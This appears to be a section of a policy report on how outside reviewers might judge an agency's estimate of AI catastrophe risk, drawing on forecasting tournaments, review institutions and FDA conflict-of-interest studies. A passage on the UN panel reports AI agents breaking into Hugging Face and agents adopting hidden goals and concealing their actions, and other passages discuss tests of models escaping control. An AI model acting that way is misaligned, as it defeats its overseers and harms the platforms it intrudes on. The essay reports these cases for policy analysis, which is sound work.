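The method of combining answers can matter just as much. Suppose five experts had given the agency overall probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.2% and the average is about 2.3%. The rule breaks even at 0.38%, so it fails on the median and passes on the average. The agency would have to defend its choice between the two, and a statistician is better placed than an AI engineer to judge that defense.

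Wording can move answers even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and the selection of participants among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that in the Institute's own research, members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. An Institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected experts and practiced forecasters to be less susceptible, but nobody in the exchange knew by how much.

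Outsiders have already corrected AI forecasting research in this way. Comments under *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, describe an error in a question that involved predicting other people's predictions. A blogger who writes as titotal explained the error, and the Institute revised its report.

RAND's AI chapter has a similar problem that a careful outsider could have caught. Willis and colleagues cite a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them AI experts, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The description matches the expert half of a 2022 forecasting tournament, but the 5% was the AI experts' median. The chapter omits the 0.73% estimate from the tournament's generalists. RAND's summary of trends is also inconsistent. One table lists the risk from AI as increasing, but according to the accompanying text,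 any change is difficult to determine with confidence.

AI knowledge matters most for judging the estimates that the agency multiplies together. For example, a specialist might know that the agency based its 10% chance of escape on an outdated test, and that 3% is more realistic. Using 3% would lower the total to 0.3%, and the rule would fail. A panel of statisticians might approve every step of the calculation without knowing that the test was outdated.

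The last judgment in the chain, the 20%, also needs reviewers from outside AI. An AI researcher may know whether a model could design a dangerous virus but not how hard it would be to make one. Willis and colleagues write that going from knowing about a toxic molecule to producing it is a barrier in its own right. A chemist or a biosecurity specialist would be better able to judge that difficulty.

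The safeguards question also requires both kinds of expertise. An economist would ask whether the agency had measured the one-tenth cut against what developers do today or against a world with no precautions. Only someone familiar with the companies' practices could say how much the choice of baseline matters.

### Whether specialists judge AI risk better than generalists

The best evidence on this question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The Institute recruited 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants worked in teams through four stages, explained their reasoning in writing and could win prizes for good arguments. Because nobody could check forecasts for 2100, the Institute rewarded participants for predicting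 each other's forecasts for distant dates.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports the median answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| AI-caused event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
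| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figures were several times higher than the generalists' throughout. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because nobody would soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. An agency that put specialists and generalists on one panel should therefore not count on them to agree.

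The experts may also have been an unusual group. Readers of the Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to extinction risks. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who signed up and stayed were those most interested in extinction, the table overstates how worried AI experts are in general.

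By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

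This favors the experts, but only modestly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the superforecasters were more accurate on those questions. Specialists may simply expect technology to advance quickly, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

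The Institute found no link between how well people did on the short-range questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks therefore do not show that their 3% estimate for extinction is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, which indirectly weakens their low estimate of extinction risk. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or transform the economy to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' low estimate therefore came partly from doubting that such AI would arrive. But the experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups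 made the same assumption, so they disagreed about more than how fast AI would progress.

By 2026, generalist forecasters had caught up with specialists in how fast they expected AI to advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had over nine months. They also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

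Both groups may still have been too cautious. The survey asked for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was close to both medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

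For the invented panel, this suggests that a well-informed generalist could now judge the 50% for future capabilities about as well as many specialists, as long as somebody gave the panel current data. The record is much less useful for judging the 10% and the 20%, since nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of an AI catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute totaling $10.08 million over three years (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*, 2025). It also recommended $1.071 million for the panel of AI experts, under its program on risks from advanced AI (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). The same foundation, under its new name, is on RAND's list of supporters. Hadshar reports that the Institute kept a question about catastrophic biological risk out of the main tournament,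 and asked it in a survey afterwards, because funders worried about spreading dangerous information. An agency that wanted elicitation specialists with no link to AI risk philanthropy would have to look beyond the people who have done the most work on AI forecasts.

### Errors that only insiders would see

The main objection to outside reviewers is that they would miss mistakes only insiders could recognize. The tournament results cannot show how serious this problem is, because the tournament compared AI specialists with generalists, and many AI specialists have never worked for a frontier developer. The benchmark scores that surprised both groups were also public. Secret information is a different problem, because a panel without access to it cannot make up for that by reading more.

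The usual answer to outside reviewers' lack of AI expertise is to have developers' employees testify but not review, as they would for a panel without financial ties. The agency would not need a waiver for an Anthropic engineer who only testified, and it could publish her answers to show readers what she contributed. The panel would still need at least one member who understood AI well enough to question her, such as a university researcher with no company funding. Otherwise, the statisticians might accept a confident answer that a specialist would have challenged.

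Because the rule would cost each developer $1 billion, a company would have good reason to tell the panel if it knew the agency's test made its models look too dangerous, and to keep quiet if it knew the test made them look too safe. The panel would probably hear more testimony about errors that raised the estimate than about errors that lowered it, so its corrections would tend to push the figure down.

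The agency could reduce this tilt by also taking testimony from people who know the companies but would not pay for the rule, such as former employees without shares and evaluators like METR. It could put the same written questions to all five developers, so that one evasive answer would stand out if the other four answered plainly. If none of them had published or shared the relevant test results, the panel could at least say that it had been unable to check the evidence behind the 10%.

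## Handing the review to an independent institution

If critics can find a financial tie or an awkward quotation for almost every qualified expert, an agency could argue over names indefinitely. Some people would instead have the reviewers chosen by an institution that answers to neither the agency nor the developers. That institution would also check the reviewers' interests and run the review. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of separation in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critique of that panel, because "transparency reveals influence" but "structural separation is what limits it."

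In the invented example, the agency wrote the 1% estimate and wants its $5 billion rule to survive. Its officials could appoint six people who disclose no conflicts of interest but all think the danger is high, and after an election, new officials could appoint six who all think it is low. Neither panel would violate the conflict-of-interest rules, and the agency decides whether a panel is balanced. An outside institution would have less reason to prefer either result. It might also protect the review from suspicion. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of national science academies, allegations of a conflict can undermine a report no matter how competent its panel is.

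### Three routes under the Bulletin

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lets an agency hire an outside organization, such as a scientific society, a firm that specializes in peer review or an experienced nonprofit, to pick the reviewers and manage the review. OMB's example is the Department of Energy, which used the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to find reviewers from many different societies. The Bulletin's rules on conflicts and disclosure still apply. The agency also still controls the money and the charge to reviewers, so a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to choose people the agency will like.

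The agency could also turn to the National Academies, either by relying on the principal findings of one of their reports or by asking them to review its draft. Either option replaces the Bulletin's usual requirements, including the duty to answer reviewers in writing, but an agency that wanted the public's trust would be wise to publish an answer anyway. Relying on a report works only if its principal findings include what the agency needs. If an Academies committee described five published estimates of AI catastrophe and endorsed none of them, the agency would still have no figure. That could easily happen, since RAND's researchers declined to give a figure.

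No Academies report appears to have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the agency would probably have to commission a new one. Academies studies often take more than a year, and AI could change a lot in that time, though reviewing an existing draft should be quicker.

The Academies are private, but federal agencies pay for many of their studies. In 2025 the government canceled many of its contracts with them, and they laid off staff. This gives the Academies a reason to avoid offending the agencies that still hire them. It does not show that they would change a finding, and they also have a scientific reputation to protect. But a developer unhappy with a 1% estimate could call the Academies' need for contracts a conflict of interest, just as it could a professor's grant.

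An agency's other option is to propose a different procedure, which the head of OMB's regulatory office must approve after consulting the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. OMB's introduction gives the example of asking a respected third party, such as the Health Effects Institute, to carry out the whole assessment. The agency must list the arrangement in its public agenda of planned reviews and report to OMB each year how often it used such procedures.

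### The Health Effects Institute model

The Health Effects Institute, based in Boston, studies how air pollution affects health. Founded in 1980, it has traditionally drawn its core funding in roughly equal shares from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry. A committee of outside scientists, not the sponsors, chooses and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes a commentary on them.

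The institute's best-known work is a reanalysis of two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The EPA relied partly on these studies when it tightened its limits on the particles in the 1990s. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, which included confidential information about participants. Harvard University, whose researchers had led one of the studies, asked the institute to arrange the reanalysis. The institute gave a new team access to the data under confidentiality rules, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Because carmakers had helped pay for the institute, industry could not easily dismiss the result as the EPA's own work.

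An AI institute could do something similar with developers' unpublished tests. It could hold evidence like the material Anthropic removed from METR's public report, let a team of statisticians and AI specialists rerun the analysis, and publish the conclusions without the data. In the invented draft, the team could check whether the agency's estimate of a 10% chance of escape was based on a flawed test, without anyone at Anthropic having to see OpenAI's results.

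The funding would be harder to copy. Suppose the institute cost $20 million a year, with half from the government and half from five frontier developers in equal shares. Each developer would pay $2 million, which is small beside the $1 billion it would lose under the rule. The budget would fall by a tenth if one developer left and by half if the government did. Carmakers also had a legal reason to care about the research, because the Clean Air Act forbids emission controls that create unreasonable health risks. Frontier developers have no comparable federal duty, so they could leave more easily.

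Joint funding reassures people mainly when the funders want different answers. Carmakers generally preferred looser limits than the EPA did, so each could watch the other. If an administration opposed to AI regulation shared the cost of an AI institute with the developers, both might welcome a low estimate. The institute would then need another funder with the opposing interest, and that funder's views would need examining too.

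The team that checked the air pollution studies also had records of deaths to reanalyze. An AI institute could audit a test of whether models evade human control, but no data exist that would settle whether the chance that an escape kills a million people is 20%. The air pollution work took about three years, and a review of AI tests that took as long might describe models nobody still used.

### Secret evidence

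The Bulletin's national security exemption applies only where review would interfere with secrecy or speed. Some of the evidence on AI catastrophe may be classified, but that would not necessarily exempt an agency's estimate from outside review. An agency that published a 1% estimate could no longer claim that the number was secret, though it could still argue that reviewers would need to see secret tests to judge it.

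OMB also explains that an agency that first releases information under an exemption may have to get it reviewed if it later uses it in a rule. A classified estimate that stayed inside the government would not need review, because the Bulletin covers only what agencies release to the public. If the agency later used the estimate to justify the $5 billion rule, the review requirement would apply.

OMB suggests a rigorous but confidential review for assessments that are too sensitive to release early. An independent institution could run one with reviewers who hold security clearances. But the government decides who gets a clearance, and many academics and former employees of AI developers don't have one. The agency would regain some of the control over choosing reviewers that it had meant to give up.

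### The government's testing center

The obvious federal body to review an estimate, or the evidence behind it, is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its scientists could bring the government's technical knowledge to a review without working for a developer. In 2026, however, its independence from the White House came into dispute.

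The center's leadership was already unsettled. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent institute, became acting director. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration told the center in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

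According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior center officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

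On November 8, the Associated Press reported that center officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

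The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement. The anonymous accounts and The Information's report broadly agree, which makes a closer tie to the White House likely, but no source describes the White House changing a test result.

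Scientists have also objected to changes in the rules meant to protect such results. *NCME Signs Scientific Integrity Letter* (Stringer, 2026) reports that in October, the National Council on Measurement in Education and 19 scientific and professional organizations asked Lutnick to reconsider revisions to the Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy. The EPA made a similar change in 2025, replacing its independent research office with a unit in the administrator's own office. *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) gives one agency official's view of the effect.

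If the center wrote the estimate, White House supervision would not violate the Bulletin, which requires independent reviewers but not independent authors. The White House could then influence the 1% figure at the start and, through OMB, judge the rule based on it at the end. Reviewers from outside the government would be the main check between those two stages, and they could be a strong one, because the agency would have to explain its data and models to them even if the center had published none of its tests.

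Using the center's scientists as reviewers is more awkward. If the Department of Homeland Security wrote the estimate, the Bulletin would still let them review it, because its ban depends on who employs a scientist, not on whom the scientist reports to. Section 208 would not stop them either, since having a supervisor in the White House is not a financial interest. Yet the authors and reviewers might answer to the same people. The officials moving to the White House would be especially poor reviewers because they would be close to policy decisions. An agency could use a staff scientist with no management role and disclose the reporting line. It would be safer to treat the center's tests as evidence and find reviewers elsewhere.

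Kratsios helps manage the center, and his office advises OMB on whether to approve alternatives to ordinary peer review. If an agency asked to have an independent institute review the center's work instead, OMB would have to consult his office.

### Three panels outside the United States

Other governments have built institutions to assess AI risk with some independence from AI companies. An American agency could use them for comparison, though none of them operates under the Bulletin.

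The largest attempt is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or an affiliation. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

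The panel's conflict rule became firmer during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts. The final resolution requires full disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and throughout a member's term. But it does not require anyone to publish the declarations or specify when a member must stay out of a discussion. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel's first report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and included no declarations by members. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture.

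The question became more pressing in September. On the 21st, the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

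The UN says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. This addresses interference by UN officials, but not what the panel does once a member has disclosed a tie. Under the National Academies' policy, someone would have to decide whether the tie was a conflict and, if it was unavoidable, say so publicly. The brief was hardly gentle on the industry, so the ties did not obviously soften it. But a donor who worries about AI risk might welcome an alarming brief, so its tone alone cannot rule out bias.

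Governments also distrusted one another's influence. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Inquirer Plus reported that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. An American agency could hardly rely on the panel's work while its government took that view.

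The European Union's panel is stricter than the UN's about ties to companies. It advises on matters such as which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a label that brings extra legal duties. The European Commission (2025) adopted rules calling for panel experts who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This is close to what the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked for, and it would exclude the four company employees on the UN panel. Experts must declare their interests when they apply and update the declaration when their circumstances change, and the Commission's AI Office can dismiss those who do not.

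The European panel is less independent of the regulator. The Commission selects up to 60 experts, and the office that can dismiss them also enforces the law they advise on. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel adopts its rules by majority vote, but its secretariat must propose them and agree to their adoption. An American agency that chose its own reviewers and banned anyone with company ties would have much the same arrangement.

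The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after hosting a summit in 2023, gives company employees a different role. Staff at companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind could comment on drafts of the January 2025 edition, but the writers decided what went in. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the report. About 100 experts contributed to that edition, and 30 countries and several international bodies nominated an advisory panel. The report lists the companies but doesn't publish their comments, so readers cannot tell what changes the companies asked for or got. The Bulletin would require more disclosure, because an agency must publish the substance of reviewers' comments even if it leaves off their names.

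| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | European Commission, after an open call | Chair and organizers choose writers; governments nominate advisers |
| Company employees | May be members | Excluded | May comment on drafts |
| Disclosure | Required, but the resolution does not require publication | Required, with dismissal possible | Names and affiliations published |
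| Disagreement | Report notes that "no member endorses every point" | Members can vote | Writers describe the range of expert views |

Neither the UN brief nor the 2025 safety report gave a single probability of catastrophe. The UN panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as reassurance. According to the safety report, some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. An agency deciding whether the probability is above 0.38% would learn from such reports what the experts disagree about, but it would still have to choose a figure.

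### Who appoints and who pays

An independent institution stops agency officials from picking reviewers who will agree with them, which matters most when the officials hold strong views or have just replaced others who did. The EPA's ban on committee members who held its grants showed how quickly a new administrator can change a committee's membership. An institution with its own selection rules would be harder to change.

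Handing the review to an independent institution does much less about the reviewers' own interests, because the institution has to recruit from the same small field. The critique of the UN panel shows how small that field is. One of its writers, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The website that published the critique has received grants from the Omidyar Network, and the panel lists a fund of that name among its funders. Both connections were disclosed, and neither makes the argument wrong, but an institution looking for AI experts with no such links would quickly run short. It would still have to choose between excluding people with ties and balancing them against each other. The Academies have faced that choice for decades, and critics have still found undisclosed industry ties on their committees.

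Whoever appoints the institution's leaders and pays its bills can still influence the review. In the invented example, the agency might hire a statistical society to choose six reviewers. The society could publish its selection criteria before seeing any names, and the agency could pay the full fee in advance so that the society would not lose money over an unwelcome report. Both steps would cost almost nothing. But the society might still want the next contract, and the agency would still write the charge to the reviewers. It could ask whether 1% is "within the range of reasonable estimates", which reviewers could easily approve, or whether the evidence supports a probability above 0.38%, where a "no" could defeat the rule. To be independent, the institution would need the right to change that question.

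## Whether financial ties change expert judgment

Even an independent institution would have to decide whether to appoint people with financial ties to AI companies, such as an Anthropic employee or a professor with a Google grant. The decision would be easier if the institution knew how much such ties change people's conclusions. The best evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees of outside experts often vote on whether a drug is safe and effective. Members disclose their financial ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug.

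### Votes on FDA committees

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. The researchers counted ties such as investments, consulting, research contracts and speaking fees, and noted whether each tie was to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) or to a competitor. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting expert had disclosed a tie. Only 76 meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular product.

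Experts with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting who had none. If half of the untied members voted yes, about 55% of the tied members would. Strangely, the effect came from ties to competitors. Experts with those ties were 20% more likely to vote yes. Ties to the sponsor had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings allowed that comparison, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA may already have screened out people with the strongest ties to sponsors, or that a tie to any drug company may indicate general sympathy with the industry.

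They then removed everyone with a tie and recounted the votes. No meeting's outcome changed. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8, but some of that shift comes simply from counting fewer votes. A committee that votes 10 to 3 for a drug and loses three yes votes ends up at 7 to 3, even if those three people voted as their colleagues did.

At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, held outside the study period, experts who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for experts without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would instead have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Newspapers singled out this meeting because the gap was so large, so it is a poor guide to how often financial ties decide a vote.

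Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and no other affected company had odds about five times those of members with no ties, and would have an 83% chance on the same baseline.

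FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that those who took honoraria from both were actually less likely to favor the sponsor. This may be because an approval that helps one of a member's clients hurts another. Unlike Lurie and colleagues, Pham-Kanter found no evidence that ties to competitors alone affected votes.

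Effects of this size would matter most on a divided panel. Suppose seven members vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. If three of them have ties that raise their chance of voting yes to 60%, the chance of a yes majority rises from 50% to about 59%. If the ties raise those three members' chance to 83%, the chance of a yes majority is about 80%. On a panel that already leans heavily one way, the same ties would rarely change the result, which fits the recount.

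Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) combined four studies covering 629 advisory committee reports in *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Financial conflicts were associated with a 20% higher chance of a favorable recommendation, but the plausible range ran from a 1% decrease to a 45% increase. When they added clinical guidelines, opinion pieces and review articles, the estimate was 26% and the plausible range included only increases. They warned that most of the studies compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as which drug they covered.

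### Whether the tied experts know more

A financial tie may also be a sign of expertise, because companies hire people who know the subject. For *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara collected FDA committee members' degrees, publications and research grants. Members with industry ties generally published more and won more government grants. In a statistical model, they were more inclined to vote for drugs and better at judging them. Removing the ties in the model changed the chance of a yes vote only slightly.

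Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the link between financial ties and FDA committee votes depends on how ties are defined. Members with conflicts under the FDA's own narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but those with conflicts under a broader measure were significantly less likely to. They also found that after Congress tightened the FDA's conflict rules in 2007, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval rose, although the law's supporters had wanted them to fall.

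An earlier report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), compared members' votes with the FDA's final decisions. Members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely than other members to disagree with a decision to approve a drug. The report treats this as a sign of good judgment, but a member who voted yes to everything would never disagree with an approval. The FDA also hears from the committee before it decides, so its decision is not an independent check on the votes. Financial ties may have influenced the report itself, since the institute that published it takes corporate donations and had a lawyer for the drug company Pfizer on its board.

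*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), the most recent review of the field, covers 18 studies and calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence is much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings. The odds of favorable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties as for other speakers. Some of that difference is probably selection, since companies can choose whom to bring. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had paid for a speaker's trip.

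Under the proposal to keep developers' employees off an AI panel but let them testify, the panel would hear from people with a stake, whose testimony is likely to be more slanted than the votes of panel members whom an agency has checked for conflicts.

New votes are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the FDA now lets few people with conflicts take part. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, covers 17 meetings on opioids held between 2018 and 2025. It reports 15 recusals and one waiver for a financial conflict. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting on average, so there was roughly one recusal for every 33 invitations. At least on this subject, the FDA could apply strict rules without excluding many members.

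### Research that companies pay for

Financial ties might also distort the research that reviewers read. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

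The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the product. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the difference. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative and then run the trial perfectly. Krimsky and Schwab list other fields where researchers have reported a similar "funding effect", including tobacco, nutrition, chemical safety and mobile phones.

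Frontier developers run many of the tests that an AI catastrophe estimate would rely on. If the 10% chance of escape in the invented example came from a developer's own test, the developer could have changed the figure in either direction by choosing an easier or harder test. Excluding the developer's employees from the panel would not remove this problem.

### What disclosure does to advice

People who favor disclosing financial ties assume that a warned reader will correct for any resulting bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. One group of volunteers guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for accurate guesses. Another group, who had a better look at the jar, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers disclosed this to some of the guessers.

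Advisers whose conflicts of interest the researchers disclosed gave more inflated advice than advisers whose conflicts stayed hidden. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off. Cain writes in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation that also reports the experiments, that disclosure may warn an audience to "cover its ears" while encouraging advisers to "yell even louder". Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel free to do so once listeners have had fair warning.

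Cain explains the weak discounting partly by anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen. In an older experiment, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone numbers and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. People with higher digits tended to guess later years, even though they knew their phone numbers were irrelevant. Similarly, an official who reads that a reviewer puts the risk at 10%, and then learns that the reviewer owns shares in an AI developer, will find it hard to disregard the 10% when judging the risk.

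Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, ran further experiments, including one in which advisers recommended house prices, and found evidence for both explanations of why advisers exaggerate. A later replication of the house experiment confirmed that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure, but found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people they advised.

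Other experiments show that disclosure can reduce bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect depends on what advisers think is expected of them. Disclosure reminds advisers of those expectations, so it lowers bias where the norm is to put clients first and raises it where people expect everyone to look after themselves. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In Cain's view, most real bias is unintentional, and an expert who doesn't know she is biased can't easily correct for it.

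Reputation might also restrain advisers. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had advisers compete for clients in another coin-jar experiment. They argue that when advisers compete, mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary and can still make matters worse. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. They cite research showing that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, while a similar federal law hardly changed average company payments to prescribers.

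Scientists can also fail to discount research when its authors have conflicts of interest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and elsewhere found that telling a journal's peer reviewers about authors' conflicts did not change the reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of the papers' quality (Maderer, 2019, *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*).

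A reviewer of an AI risk estimate is in the adviser's position, and the agency is in the guesser's. But a federal review has safeguards that the coin-jar experiments lacked. The agency publishes the reviewers' names, and other reviewers can contradict a figure that looks inflated. Scientists reviewing a government report probably also see their job as putting the public first, and Sah found that disclosure helps in that setting. The experiments are therefore good reason for an agency not to rely on disclosure alone, but they do not show that disclosure would make a federal panel more biased.

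### How far this carries over to AI

Pham-Kanter's most reassuring result, that ties to several companies leave no visible bias, probably does not apply to an industry-wide AI rule. A drug approval helps the sponsor and may hurt its competitors. In the invented example, the rule would cost each of the five frontier developers $1 billion. A professor with grants from both OpenAI and Google would have two funders with the same reason to want a low estimate, so her ties would add up instead of canceling out. The COX-2 meeting is a closer match because the committee judged similar products from several companies at once.

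It is also unclear whether financial ties would bias experts toward higher or lower estimates. A drug company always wants its drug approved, but an AI developer might benefit from strict rules. In the theory of regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues trace to work by Stigler in 1971, established companies want strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. If the $1 billion cost drove two of the five developers out of the market, each of the other three would come out ahead as long as the customers it gained were worth more than $1 billion to it. Its employees would then have a financial reason to support a high estimate.

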